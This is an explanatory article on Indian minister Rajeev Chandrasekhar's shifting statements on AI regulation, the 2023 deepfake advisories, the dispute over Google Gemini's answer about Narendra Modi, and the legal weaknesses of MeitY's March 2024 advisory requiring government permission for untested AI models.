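# Rajeev Chandrasekhar on AI regulation: from "no separate legislation" to India's March 2024 AI advisory

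## What Chandrasekhar said about regulating AI in 2023

Rajeev Chandrasekhar was minister of state, a junior minister, at India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) in 2023 and early 2024, serving under the cabinet minister Ashwini Vaishnaw. During 2023 he said that India would pass no separate law on artificial intelligence and would regulate AI only where it harmed users. On 1 March 2024 his ministry told platforms to get the government's permission before offering untested AI models, a demand it dropped two weeks later. His earlier promises were less clear than the phrase "no separate legislation" suggests, which makes it harder to judge how far the demand was a change of mind.

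### Intermediaries, safe harbour and advisories

The Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act) is India's main law on electronic communications and the liability of online services. Its central category is the intermediary, which Hindustan Times' *Centre questions Meta's 'intermediary' status over Facebook, Instagram ads* (2026) describes as any person or company that receives, stores or passes on electronic records for others. The term also covers providers of services related to those records, so search engines and social networks both qualify. Chatbots are harder to classify because they compose their own answers. In July 2026, the government told Parliament that an AI service's status depends on the nature of the service and the functions it performs, as ANI reported in *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026).

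Section 79 of the Act gives intermediaries, such as video platforms, a "safe harbour" that protects them from liability for what their users post. AZB & Partners' *India AI Regulatory Tracker* (2026) explains that to keep this protection, an intermediary must carry out the "due diligence" duties in the IT Rules, a set of 2021 rules under the Act. The duty most relevant here is Rule 3(1)(b), which requires intermediaries to act to keep users from sharing certain kinds of unlawful content, including impersonation and obscenity.

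An advisory is a letter in which a ministry tells companies how it reads the duties they already have. It is neither a statute, which Parliament passes, nor a rule, which the government makes under powers that a statute gives it. The difference still mattered in August 2026, when MeitY was considering a rule that would oblige intermediaries to comply with its advisories, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026). There would be little need for such a rule if advisories were already binding. According to Khaitan & Co's *India's evolving intermediary framework*, once following the ministry's directions counts as due diligence, a platform that ignores them could weaken its safe harbour.

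### March and April 2023: the slides and the parliamentary reply

Chandrasekhar wanted to replace the IT Act. He presented the outline of a successor, the Digital India Act, at a public consultation in Bengaluru on 9 March 2023, and the ministry released the slides the next day, as Inc42 reported in *Digital India Act*. MeitY's slides, *Proposed Digital India Act, 2023* (2023), compare 2000, when 5.5 million Indians were online and there was one type of intermediary, with 2023, when 850 million were online and there were many types. The slides list AI as one of the new types, alongside search engines and gaming, and officials wanted separate rules for each.

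The main proposal on AI is a single bullet point. MeitY wanted to define "hi-risk AI systems" and regulate them through a "legal, institutional quality testing framework" covering algorithmic accountability, undiscovered security flaws, and the use of AI to target advertisements and moderate content. The ministry did not explain what would make a system high-risk, who would do the testing, or at what stage it would happen. In the next bullet, on spy-camera glasses and other wearable devices that invade privacy, the ministry did propose stringent regulation "before market entry", with identity checks on buyers and criminal penalties. Officials were evidently willing to specify pre-market control when they wanted it. Under a later slide on accountability, digital companies would carry out "periodic risk assessments", which sounds more like supervision of services already running. The wording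 of a slide deck is weak evidence, but nothing in this one amounts to a licensing requirement for AI models.

The plan was much tougher on platforms in general. One slide includes the question of whether intermediaries should have "Safe Harbour" at all. Lokmat Times reported Chandrasekhar's reasoning in *Centre relooks at 'safe harbour' provision for internet intermediaries in digital era* (2023). He said the protection had rested on the idea that platforms had no control over what their users created, and he doubted that the protection was still needed. The Leaflet quotes him proposing that India consider removing the section 79 protection completely and making platforms responsible for misinformation and for toxic and illegal content. He already thought the law had been too lenient with large platforms when he went on to speak about AI and innovation.

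On 5 April 2023, less than a month after Bengaluru, Vaishnaw made the statement that commentators would quote as India's refusal to regulate AI. In a written reply, he told the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament, that the government was "not considering bringing a law or regulating the growth of artificial intelligence". He was answering a question from the MP Shyam Singh Yadav, a few days after the chief executive of the software company Zoho had written to the government asking for immediate action, according to Inc42's *Despite Concerns And Risks, No Plans To Regulate AI*. Vaishnaw acknowledged bias, privacy violations and uncertainty over who is responsible for harm, and pointed to the government's work on standards and best practices. Chandrasekhar replied that day to a separate question about ChatGPT. Deccan Herald reported that he described it as a large language model launched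 by OpenAI and said that "there are still many challenges with these types of models". The report includes no comment from him on legislation.

### May to August 2023: guardrails and the "prism of user harm"

Chandrasekhar said "We are not going to regulate AI but we will create guardrails" at the second consultation on the Digital India Act, in Mumbai on 23 May 2023, according to *Digital India Act to curb high-risk AI, enable startup innovation* (Parul, 2023). He said there would be "no separate legislation" and that part of the Digital India Act would deal with threats from high-risk AI. But *New Tech to Face Regulation Wall in User Harm Cases* (Financial Express, 2023) quotes him as saying at the same event, "We intend to regulate AI through the prism of user harm."

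The two remarks contradict each other unless "regulate AI" means something different in each. Most likely, he was rejecting a law about the technology itself and accepting rules about its effects on people. His other remarks in Mumbai fit that reading. BusinessWorld reported that he told the audience he was not a "big fan" of regulating emerging technologies, and that the government would ban nothing in the field of innovation unless it was linked with user harm. Sectoral regulators, such as the central bank, could add their own safeguards. According to Parul, he also promised that the Act would not make life difficult for startups.

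Chandrasekhar was less relaxed in other remarks that day. He said the draft would mark out "no go areas" for AI, and that much of the Act would be a framework for the government to fill in later through rules, according to The Hindu's *Digital India Bill draft to be released in June*. Putting AI inside such an Act would have given officials considerable room to add duties later without going back to Parliament for a new statute. Lawyers from the firm Ikigai Law attended and left expecting a chapter of guardrails for emerging technology. They also reported, in Ikigai Law's *TechTicker Issue 46* (2023), that the government was considering a body modelled on the planned data protection board instead of a separate regulator, and that this body might look into online harms.

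On 9 June, at an event to mark nine years of Narendra Modi's government, Chandrasekhar applied the phrase to regulation in general. He said the government would regulate AI "or any regulation" "through the prism of user harm", and called this a new philosophy that had begun in 2014, the year Modi took office. Platforms that operate in India "will mitigate user harm", he said, according to Udayavani's *Govt will regulate AI, other tech from perspective of harm* (2023). He blamed the previous, Congress-led government for section 79, which in his view had given big technology companies a free run.

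He was much less worried about employment. He said AI would not threaten jobs in the next few years, though it might after five to seven. Anurag Mehra of the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay quotes his argument that AI at the time could perform tasks but could not reason, and that most jobs need reasoning. Mehra (2023), in *India Can Afford to Wait and Watch Before Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, thought this only partly right, since India has many routine, low-skill jobs made up of tasks that AI can do. Job losses also fit poorly into a user-harm test, because a worker replaced by a program may never have used it.

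A month later Chandrasekhar qualified his position further in an interview with the news agency IANS, which Lokmat Times' *Won't regulate AI, will create guardrails to curb AI user harm* (2023) dates to 10 July. He said the government would not regulate the use cases of AI but would regulate the harm to users and create guardrails that imposed "the obligation of safe use on all AI platforms", in the fuller version that Eastern Mirror carried. This is hard to reconcile with the promise to single out high-risk AI, because regulators commonly judge whether AI is high-risk by its use. For example, a system that screens job applicants worries them more than one that recommends songs. His own ministry also departed from this position. Mohanty and Sahu (2024), in *India's Advance on AI Regulation*, quote a senior MeitY official who said publicly that the government was looking at regulating AI's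 applications instead of the technology.

On 2 August, an MP asked whether the government assessed AI systems before deploying them in its ministries. In his written answer, MeitY's *AI Solution* (2023), Chandrasekhar said that the National Informatics Centre, the government's IT arm, assessed whether a project had enough data of sufficient quality. The assessment reports were not public. The exchange concerned the government's own projects, and he did not suggest extending such assessments to private companies.

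### The fate of the Digital India Act

All of this depended on a new Act. In May Chandrasekhar promised a draft in the first week of June and hoped to finish within the calendar year. In July he told IANS that the Act had been drafted. On 6 December he told the Global Technology Summit, "We have the draft ready," but conceded that it would not become law before the 2024 general election. He said too little time remained for the extensive consultation that the prime minister insisted on for every digital law. Rediff's *Digital India Act won't be in place before 2024 election* (2023) also quotes him as saying that India did not want to "overtly demonise AI" by viewing it only in terms of safety and trust.

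The government seems never to have published the draft. Index on Censorship's *Looking forward* (2024) found it still committed to the Act after the election, but by November 2024, Mohanty and Sahu wrote, MeitY was considering amendments to the IT Act as a quicker route. Mandal and Rishikaa (2025), in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, noted that no draft had yet circulated and relied on the 2023 slides to describe the proposal. The IT Act is still in force, and in November 2026 the government was weighing changes to section 79, according to Business Standard's *Govt weighs removing 'blanket protection' for social media platforms* (2026). The government continued to reject a separate AI law well after Chandrasekhar left office, until officials began to speak of one in 2026, as The Pioneer reported in *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026).

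On the day he conceded the delay, Chandrasekhar also answered a parliamentary question about problems arising from AI. In that reply, MeitY's *Problems Arising by the Use of AI* (2023), he accepted that emerging technologies needed guardrails and said the government had already established a framework to protect citizens from user harms through the IT Act and the IT Rules. Nine months earlier, however, his ministry's slides had listed the lack of adequate rules for emerging technology among the IT Act's limitations. At the summit on the same day as his reply, he also pointed out that the Act does not contain the word "internet".

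### What he had committed himself to

Some observers thought the government had reversed its position long before March 2024. In August 2023, Mehra described a "U-turn" between April, when the government said it would not regulate AI, and June, when Chandrasekhar spoke of regulating it on the basis of user harm. GZERO Media's *Should India roll the dice on AI regulation* also describes the government as flip-flopping over the same two months.

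The government's public line did change by June. Vaishnaw had denied in Parliament in April that there was any plan to regulate AI, but Ikigai Law noted that by early June he was talking about a regulatory framework. A change of position in June poorly describes Chandrasekhar, though, because the April statement was Vaishnaw's and Chandrasekhar's ministry had already included the regulation of high-risk AI in its slides in March. Mohanty and Sahu say the government "oscillated" and attribute its fragmented approach to differing views within the establishment, which fits the dates better.

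Chandrasekhar had ruled out a standalone AI statute and bans on innovation that did not harm users, and he had promised to treat startups leniently. But the "guardrails", "no go areas" and "obligation of safe use" he spoke of were all duties that he meant platforms to carry, and he had never promised to leave AI companies alone.

Under a rule that applies after harm, a company can release a model without approval but is held responsible for the damage, for instance by losing its safe harbour. A check before release requires the company to pass a test or obtain approval before the public can use the model. Chandrasekhar's language mostly fits the first approach, since a platform can "mitigate user harm" only once it has users. An obligation of safe use goes somewhat further, because a prudent company would test its model to meet it, but the company would still not need official approval.

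Two pieces of weak evidence point the other way. The slides included a "quality testing framework", which could have meant tests before release. In Mumbai, Chandrasekhar also spoke approvingly of the testimony that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had just given to the United States Congress in favour of limits on the industry. Ikigai Law noted that licensing AI was among the ideas discussed at that hearing, but The Hindu does not report that Chandrasekhar endorsed it.

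A legal expert whom Mohanty and Sahu interviewed objected to harm-based regulation on principle, "because the harm has already occurred" by the time it applies. That objection implies a need for some earlier control. Chandrasekhar had partly conceded this by promising special treatment for high-risk AI, but he did not say what the earlier control would be. In these statements he neither proposed nor ruled out requiring companies to get the government's permission to release a model. With the Digital India Act put off until after the election, any new demand on AI companies would have to come through the IT Act, the IT Rules and the ministry's advisories. The ministry had already sent platforms the first of these advisories, on deepfakes.

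## The deepfake advisories and the Gemini dispute, November 2023 to February 2024

### What the ministry asked of platforms

In early November 2023, a deepfake video of the actor Rashmika Mandanna went viral on Indian social media. Chandrasekhar later defined deepfakes for Parliament, in MeitY's *Action Against Deepfakes* (2024), as audio or video created or altered with AI to deceive. Within days of the video's spread, the ministry sent an advisory to "significant social media intermediaries", the IT Rules' term for the largest social networks. Indian Broadcasting World linked the advisory to the video, which had drawn sharp reactions from Mandanna and her co-star Amitabh Bachchan.

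The ministry wanted these networks to make reasonable efforts to identify deepfakes and to remove them within 36 hours of a report, according to Odisha News Times' *Union Government issues advisory to social media intermediaries to identify misinformation*. On 8 December Chandrasekhar told Parliament, in MeitY's *Potential Dangers Posed by AI Tools* (2023), that the ministry was drawing attention to duties the networks already had. One of those duties was stricter than the 36-hour limit, giving networks 24 hours to take down impersonations after a complaint. The MP K.C. Venugopal had asked what frameworks the government was considering for the risks of AI, and Chandrasekhar cited only existing law in his answer.

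Prime Minister Narendra Modi urged the media to educate the public about deepfakes at a party event on 17 November, according to narendramodi.in's *PM Modi addresses Diwali Milan programme at BJP HQ, New Delhi* (2023). He repeated the warning to students at a government hackathon on 19 December, the date given in AICTE's *SIH Interaction*. Meanwhile, Ashwini Vaishnaw, the cabinet minister, had announced that the government would write regulations on deepfakes. The policy researcher Pranesh Prakash said in Krishnan's *Can India tackle deepfakes?* (2023) that it was unclear what precise problem the minister wanted to solve or which legal provision he meant to use.

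The ministry issued a second advisory, almost certainly on 26 December, before it issued any regulations. Some accounts give the date as 23 December, but Chandrasekhar twice told Parliament in February that it was 26 December, the ministry used the same date when it referred to the advisory in March, and Mishra's *MeitY issues advisory to curb deepfakes & misinformation on social media* reported it on 26 December itself.

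The advisory went to all intermediaries, and the ministry asked for more than it had in November. MeitY's *Issue of Deepfakes in India* (2024) lists nine directions. Platforms had to tell users, at registration and at every login, what Rule 3(1)(b) prohibits, and warn them of the criminal penalties. They had to identify and remove misinformation and impersonation, including deepfakes, and let victims report violations inside the app. The ministry also wanted them to keep out advertisements for illegal loan and betting apps, which have little to do with deepfakes. A platform that did not comply would lose its safe harbour.

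Even Chandrasekhar's list of nine directions is incomplete, since he introduced it with "inter alia" ("among other things"). The ministry did not share the full advisory, as JURIST's *India government issues advisory to combat deepfakes on social media platforms* (2023) noted, so anyone outside the companies that received it had to rely on his summary and a press release.

Chandrasekhar had never said in his speeches what counted as user harm. In the press release reproduced in Vikaspedia's *MeitY issues advisory to all intermediaries to comply with existing IT rules* (2023), the ministry calls the content covered by Rule 3(1)(b) the "11 listed user harms". On this wording, user harm was whatever the IT Rules already prohibited, and regulating AI through user harm meant enforcing Rule 3(1)(b). Both advisories fit that approach, since they dealt with material that users put on platforms and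 neither is known to have required developers of AI models to do anything before release.

### From users' posts to a chatbot's answers

Chandrasekhar was already applying Rule 3(1)(b) to alleged bias in AI models. In mid-November an X user posted a screenshot in which Google's chatbot Bard declined to summarise an article from OpIndia, an Indian website that supports the government, calling the site biased and unreliable. Chandrasekhar replied on 16 November that "AI models with bias" violated platforms' obligations under the rule (Mishra, 2023, *Platforms with algo biases not protected under IT rule*). He added that aggrieved people could file police complaints and that safe harbour would not protect Google.

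With deepfakes, the ministry was asking platforms to police their users, but in this case Chandrasekhar was accusing a company over what its own product had written. He alleged bias, which is harder to establish than impersonation. His argument about Gemini three months later was mostly the same.

In January the ministry was reportedly planning to amend the IT Rules to cover bias in AI models. The Free Press Journal's *Govt Said To Be Working On Fresh AI Rules To Control Bias* (2024) relays an Economic Times report of the plan, based on unnamed sources. Developers would have to stress-test their models and try them in a "sandbox", a closed test environment, to find and correct bias before release. Officials would keep biased models out of open use. The measures of bias would include caste, religion, community and national security. Unnamed sources are weak evidence, but this is a much clearer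 proposal for a check before release than the "quality testing framework" in the 2023 slides. It also weakens what Chandrasekhar had said about Bard, because the ministry would hardly have needed to add bias to the rules if Rule 3(1)(b) already covered it.

His own public language was milder. In his 15 January article *Hon'able Minister of State Shri. Rajeev Chandrasekhar on governing AI*, Chandrasekhar (2024) wrote that India would concentrate on AI's potential for good "rather than demonising" it, while holding platforms legally accountable for safety and trust. The next day, he described compliance with the deepfake advisory as "mixed" and promised amended IT Rules within a week, according to The Hindu's *Mixed response to advisory on Deepfakes* (2024). The amendments did not appear that week, and the latest one he listed for Parliament on 9 February dated from April 2023.

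On 20 February Chandrasekhar spoke by video to a conference in Mumbai held by Nasscom, the Indian software industry's association. *AI framework to be presented by July* (Shinde, 2024) reported that he told the conference he expected a draft framework to be "discussed and debated by June-July". When he accused Google of breaking the law three days later, Inc42 described the speech as a promise of draft laws on AI, and The Wire described it as a promise of "the first draft of AI regulations". On either reading, he had given up "no separate legislation" before the dispute over Gemini's answer about Modi.

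The speech was less definite than that. Chandrasekhar was talking about an international framework, which governments would discuss at a mid-year summit of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, a group of countries that cooperate on AI policy. He said that no single country could regulate the internet and that India had offered to lead. Storyboard18's *India pioneering global framework on Gen AI* (2024) also describes the framework as global, but adds that the government was working on domestic AI regulation and still intended to issue deepfake rules. The principle he proposed, that a platform should be "legally accountable for any harm that it causes or enables", was close to the user-harm test of the previous year. The speech shows some movement, because he now had a date for a written framework on AI, but it is little evidence of a plan for an Indian statute. The Bard post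 and the reported January plan are better evidence that his position, and the ministry's, had begun to shift before the Gemini dispute.

### The question about Modi

The South China Morning Post reported that the dispute began when the journalist Arnab Ray posted screenshots on X of answers from Gemini, the new name for Bard. The chatbot had been asked whether Modi was a fascist, and the same question about Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky. Its answer about Modi was that he had been "accused of implementing policies some experts have characterised as fascist". It attributed the accusations to factors including the Hindu nationalist ideology of his party, the BJP, "its crackdown on dissent, and its use of violence against religious minorities".

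The other two answers were much more guarded. Scroll.in's *'IT Act violation', says Union minister on Google AI tool's reply* (2024) quotes Gemini's answer on Zelensky, which called the question "complex and highly contested" and recommended nuance. Its answer on Trump gave no view, called elections a complex topic with fast-changing information, and suggested a Google search. Accounts of the episode soon became less exact. The Wire opened its article by saying that Gemini had answered yes about Modi, though it quoted the actual wording further down.

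Another X user, whom Scroll.in identifies as a journalist associated with the news website Firstpost, replied to the screenshots that Gemini was "downright malicious" and that the government should take note. Outlook India's *Govt likely to issue notice to Google* quotes the user's original post, but at least one account wrongly attributes the word "malicious" to Chandrasekhar.

Chandrasekhar answered that post on Friday 23 February, within twelve hours according to The Wire. "These are direct violations of Rule 3(1)(b)," he wrote, and "violations of several provisions of the Criminal code". He tagged Google and his own ministry, which NewsDrum (2024) took as a sign of further action.

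A senior official then told The Indian Express that the ministry was issuing Google a show-cause notice, a formal demand to justify its conduct. According to afaqs!'s *Centre to send notice to Google regarding Gemini's 'illegal' responses*, the official said Google would "stand to be prosecuted" if its reply was unsatisfactory. The official said Gemini had given objectionable answers before and that its answers about Modi prompted the notice. The Tribune's *AI tool's reply on PM has Google in trouble* also describes the notice as planned, and it is unclear whether the ministry ever sent it.

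### Whether the complaint held up

Chandrasekhar had some grounds to complain of uneven treatment. The reply about Trump seems to have come from a filter for election topics, since the question had not mentioned elections. Yet Modi's election was sooner. Indians would vote between 19 April and 1 June, as the Reuters Institute's *AI deepfakes, bad laws* notes, and Americans not until November. If Google was trying to keep Gemini out of electoral politics, it had covered Trump but missed Modi, a candidate in a country with almost a billion voters.

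The model itself could also be biased. Shivangi Narayan, who studies the social effects of algorithms, said in Scroll.in's *What do a minister's threats against Google's chatbot mean for AI* that developers' prejudices could affect how they categorise terms such as "fascist" in the data. But the screenshots are poor evidence of bias because each shows a single reply, and Prakash pointed out on the day of the accusation that a chatbot can later give the opposite answer to the same question.

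The legal accusation was much weaker. Chandrasekhar did not say which of the eleven kinds of prohibited content he meant, or name a section of the criminal code. The most likely kind is misinformation, which the rule describes as communicated "knowingly and intentionally". But critics had in fact accused Modi of fascist policies. Nover, in *A warning from India*, called Gemini's answer a "mere synopsis of expert opinion". That is a little generous to Google, because Gemini's list of reasons presented the BJP's "use of violence against religious minorities" as fact rather than as an allegation. Even so, a prosecutor would presumably have had to show that someone at Google knew the statement was false.

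The Reuters Institute connects his post with an April 2023 amendment that covered false information about the government's business. That clause applied only to material that a government fact-checking unit had identified as false, and Chandrasekhar mentioned no such finding. It is also not obvious that an opinion about whether Modi is a fascist concerns the government's "business".

The X users had complained of bias, but Prateek Waghre of the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, told Scroll.in that "the IT Rules don't say anything about bias". The technology lawyer Nikhil Narendran made the broader objection that Rule 3(1)(b) deals with information an intermediary carries for other people, not answers a chatbot composes. Nikhil Pahwa, founder of the technology policy site MediaNama, added that Gemini had replied to one person in private and that the user who posted the screenshot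 had made the answer public. He warned that holding developers liable for what a chatbot tells a single user would harm publicly usable AI in India, the kind of innovation Chandrasekhar had promised to protect.

Chandrasekhar also belonged to Modi's party, and he was judging speech about Modi two months before a general election. The lawyer Apar Gupta, quoted in The Wire, asked whether a minister or an autonomous body outside the ministry should hold such powers over online content. A regulator independent of the government could have made the same point about Trump and Modi more credibly.

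### Google's reply

Google answered by e-mail within a day, according to Outlook Business' *Gemini Not Always Reliable In Responding To Prompts*. A Google spokesperson said the company had "worked quickly to address this issue", and that Gemini "may not always be reliable" on current events and political topics. Google did not admit breaking any law.

Later accounts describe a larger concession by Google. Singh (2024), in *Google Apologizes Over Gemini's 'Unreliable' Response on PM Narendra Modi*, reports that Google apologised to the Indian government, but the e-mailed statement contains no apology. The Wire says Google "buckled quickly" and cites an internal memo in which Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called some of Gemini's responses biased and "completely unacceptable". The memo is weak evidence of a retreat over Modi, because the quoted lines do not mention India and Google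 was also facing a separate controversy over Gemini's pictures of historical figures. It had already apologised for those pictures and suspended the image generator. The Reuters Institute reports that a few weeks later Google restricted the election questions Gemini would answer in India, "out of an abundance of caution", which brought Gemini's treatment of Indian politics closer to its treatment of Trump.

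Chandrasekhar immediately rejected Google's explanation. "Sorry, unreliable does not exempt you from law," he wrote on X, in a post quoted by The Tribune, adding that Indian citizens were "not to be experimented on with unreliable platforms/algorithms/models". At the Nasscom conference he had wanted platforms to answer for the harm they caused, but now he was objecting to the release of an unreliable model, which a government can prevent only by intervening before the public can use it.

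## The advisory of 1 March 2024 and its legal force

On 1 March 2024, a week after Chandrasekhar's first post about Gemini, MeitY sent technology companies a new advisory. The recipients included Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to *India advises pre-approval for new AI deployments by tech firms*. The ministry did not publish the advisory at first, and people outside those companies read unofficial copies.

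The letter, MeitY's *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024), is two pages long. Sandip Chatterjee, the ministry's group coordinator for cyber law, signed it; neither minister did. He enclosed the December advisory and the IT Rules. He wrote that platforms were failing in their due diligence, but he did not mention Gemini.

### What the ministry asked for

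Chatterjee first told companies to ensure that AI on their services did not permit users to share content that Rule 3(1)(b) prohibits, or to break any other provision of the IT Act. This duty was mostly familiar, but in December the ministry had asked for "reasonable efforts" to prevent such sharing, according to SCC Online, a legal publisher. In March it left those words out and asked companies to ensure the result, which no large platform can guarantee.

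The next clause, which was new, required companies to ensure that their systems did not "permit any bias or discrimination or threaten the integrity of the electoral process", whether through AI or otherwise. In January officials were reportedly planning to add bias to the IT Rules, but the ministry now addressed it by letter instead. "Any bias" is an extreme standard, and because the clause covered a company's whole "computer resource", it applied to search rankings and news feeds as much as to chatbots.

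The advisory also introduced a requirement that companies get the "explicit permission of the Government of India" before offering "under-testing / unreliable" AI models to users on the "Indian Internet". The clause also covered "software(s) or algorithm(s)", so, read literally, it might have required permission for a trial version of a photo editor.

Besides getting permission, the company had to label the "possible and inherent fallibility or unreliability" of the model's output. The ministry wrote that companies "may" use a "consent popup", though the Internet Governance Project, an academic research group, describes the popup as a requirement. The ministry also wanted terms of service to warn users that they could lose their accounts or be punished for unlawful content, which largely repeated the December advisory.

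In a separate paragraph on synthetic content, the ministry advised companies to attach a "permanent unique metadata or identifier" if their services let people create or alter text, audio or video that could serve as misinformation or a deepfake. In the earlier advisories it had asked platforms to find and remove deepfakes, not to mark what their own tools produced. Almost any text could serve as misinformation, so the paragraph arguably covered every answer a chatbot gives. Chatterjee's wording also left it unclear whether the mark had to identify only the software or also the person using it, which would be much more intrusive. Making the mark permanent was a technical problem too. SFLC.in, a digital rights group, noted of later labelling rules that a screenshot is enough to get around embedded metadata.

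Chatterjee "reiterated" that breaking the IT Act or the IT Rules could bring "potential penal consequences", including prosecution, for companies and their users. He did not attach this warning to breaches of the letter itself. Press reports blurred this distinction. Rediff's *AI Model Testing*, a story from the news agency PTI, describes a warning of criminal action and quotes a harsher sentence that does not appear in the circulated text.

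Companies had 15 days, until 16 March, to send the ministry an "Action Taken-cum-Status Report", but the ministry wanted compliance "with immediate effect". A company with an arguably unreliable chatbot already online therefore needed permission immediately, though it had had no chance to seek it.

### What was missing

Chatterjee did not explain in the letter how a company could get permission. He named no office to apply to and no form to fill in, set no criteria or time limit for a decision, and offered no appeal if the government refused.

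According to Naik Naik & Company's *Navigating MEITY's Advisory On Deployment Of AI Models* (2024), developers might have to give a demonstration or undergo a stress test after applying, which resembles the plan reported in January. But the standard for passing was still unclear to another law firm, Khaitan & Co, which wrote in *MeitY Advisory Kickstarts a New Regime for AI in India* that it would be interesting to see how the government clarified the "testing threshold".

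The key terms had no definitions either. Sinha (2024), in *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory*, wrote that "undertested" and "unreliable" appear in no law or regulation and have no accepted scientific meaning, making meaningful compliance "almost impossible". IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI* adds that "Indian Internet" has no uniform definition. The phrase might have meant any service that someone in India can open, or only services offered to Indians. It is also hard to see how the clause would have worked for a model that anyone could download.

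The word "unreliable" mattered most, because it determined who had to apply for permission. On a narrow reading, developers would judge their own models and apply only if they considered them unfinished or unreliable, so a company could avoid the requirement by calling its product finished. But the ministry also wanted labels about "inherent" fallibility. If errors are inherent in AI output, every model is unreliable and every company had to apply. On that reading, a company that gave a warning like Google's recent one about Gemini would have been admitting that its model needed permission.

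### Whether a letter could require permission

MeitY almost certainly could not create a binding permission requirement through an advisory. Sinha found that the letter cited no law that would let the government demand prior approval. The law firm JSA reached a similar view in *MeitY's advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024). It said that Indian courts had repeatedly held that advisories are not binding, and it doubted that the IT Rules allowed MeitY to issue advisories on AI governance at all. Sinha also counted 17 court petitions challenging the constitutional validity of the Rules.

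SFLC.in gives the constitutional reason in its comments on a 2026 proposal. Article 19(2) of India's Constitution allows the state to restrict speech only by "law". The group cites the Supreme Court's decision in *Bijoe Emmanuel v. State of Kerala* for the principle that instructions without statutory force are not law. It adds that the government must lay rules made under the IT Act before Parliament, a step that a letter from a civil servant avoids. Stopping a company from offering a chatbot that answers political questions plausibly restricts speech, so the objection applies with some force to the permission requirement.

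Vaishnaw said on 4 March that the advisory was not binding, and JSA reports that both he and Chandrasekhar described compliance as voluntary. This is consistent with the advisory's warning of prosecution, since a company could ignore the advisory without committing an offence and still be prosecuted for breaking the Act. It is much harder to reconcile with the advisory's wording, because the ministry wrote that companies "must" have permission and gave them a deadline for reporting what they had done. According to Rediff, Vaishnaw said immediately after calling the advisory non-binding that firms should make their models public only after testing.

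MeitY did not propose a rule obliging intermediaries to follow its advisories until 30 March 2026. Before then, ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* (2026) explains, no rule explicitly tied safe harbour to compliance, and platforms could contest an advisory or delay acting on it without a clearly defined penalty. In ThePrint's *Meity moots IT rules tweaks to mandate platforms' compliance with advisories, SOPs* (2026), the Internet Freedom Foundation objects that the proposal would create a "sweeping power" to issue binding instruments. SFLC.in warned that future advisories like the one on AI could become mandatory. But the draft would also require the ministry to state the legal basis of each direction, and the 2024 letter might have failed that test because Chatterjee cited the IT Rules in general but no provision on permission.

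Even so, companies had reason to take the letter seriously. Rajkotwala and Ghopesh, in *Artificial Intelligence under India's IT Rules*, argue that platforms are likely to comply with MeitY's directions because losing their safe harbour would hurt them so much. A platform that argued in court that the intermediary rules did not cover its AI service would be arguing against its own protection, and the government has no reason to raise the question either. The paper discusses the 2026 rules, but the same incentives existed in March 2024 and help to explain why a demand with such a weak legal basis could still worry large companies.

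### Whether a chatbot is an intermediary

The IT Rules bind intermediaries, so the letter applied to AI companies only if they were intermediaries. Chatterjee addressed it to "intermediaries / platforms", but neither the Act nor the Rules defines "platform". The Internet Governance Project noted that the Rules do not explicitly include AI models among intermediaries or publishers of content, and thought a court challenge was possible.

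The Act's definition covers both handling a record for someone else and providing "any service with respect to that record", as quoted by Amnesty International (2026). Its examples, such as web hosts and online marketplaces, all handle something that someone else supplied.

Rajkotwala and Ghopesh base their argument on the words "that record". They say a company is an intermediary only for particular functions, so Google can be one when it hosts a video but not when it does something else. The courts have interpreted "any service" broadly. In Amazon's case against Amway, for example, the Delhi High Court accepted that an intermediary could store and pack goods. But those goods belonged to sellers who had already listed them, so the service still related to a record that existed independently of the service.

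Some AI services meet this condition. When a user of X asks the chatbot Grok to respond to someone's post, the post exists independently of the request, and X already stores it for its author. A standalone chatbot fits the condition poorly, because the user writes the prompt only to get an answer. Rajkotwala and Ghopesh consider the strongest counterargument, that the user is the real author because the model produces nothing without instructions. The output would then be third-party content, which safe harbour can cover. They accept this argument only where the service itself qualifies as an intermediary function, and they doubt that a chatbot's service does.

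Gemini's answer about Modi is close to the worst case for the ministry, because the user supplied a short question and the model composed the answer. If Google was the author, the IT Rules for intermediaries did not apply and section 79 never protected the answer, so the threat to remove safe harbour had no force, though Google could still have faced claims under other laws. If the user was the author, Google might have been an intermediary, but then it was odd for Chandrasekhar to accuse the company of bias over someone else's words.

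The letter did not solve this. Its clause on Rule 3(1)(b) concerned what AI permits "users" to host or share, which fits a person posting a deepfake better than a chatbot answering a question. In July 2026, more than two years after the advisory, an MP asked the government whether it would issue guidelines distinguishing AI that gives access to other people's content from AI that generates its own. In the reply reported by *AI Safe Harbour Rules*, the junior IT minister, Jitin Prasada, announced none.

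### The government's reasons and its critics

The government's best argument was about timing. In Lokmat Times' *Ministry brought advisory on AI in interest of citizens' safety* (2024), Vaishnaw said the advisory was necessary for the safety of citizens and of the democratic process, and denied that it came from a regulatory mindset. He said companies had released models without thorough testing and apologised afterwards. Chandrasekhar made the same complaint the day after the advisory went out. Rediff's *India Mandates AI Approval, Labeling* quotes him as saying, "Nobody can escape accountability by apologising later." He advised platforms to disclose that a product was on trial and get users' consent before deploying it. This was a serious argument with an election weeks away, because a correction issued after the vote does little for someone who was misled by a false answer before it.

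This argument supports testing and disclosure better than it supports requiring permission, though. Vaishnaw repeatedly mentioned tests, but the letter did not require companies to test anything. He also said that the advisory was for models on social media and did not apply to people working on AI in healthcare or agriculture, but the letter contained no such exception. If safety was the aim, that priority is questionable, since a wrong medical answer can injure someone. Vaishnaw focused on social media because of its wide reach, which makes more sense as a concern about elections.

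Chandrasekhar also presented the requirement as a benefit to companies. In a series of posts on X on 4 March that also exempted startups, he wrote that permission, labels and consent were an "insurance policy" for platforms that consumers could otherwise sue. Sinha asked which legal provision allowed the government to give extra protection to a platform that was supposedly breaking the law, and why smaller companies should go without it. The insurance comparison also fails because the advisory did not promise any immunity to companies with permission. Labels and consent might help a company in court by showing that it had warned its users, but a permit from MeitY would not obviously stop a consumer from suing.

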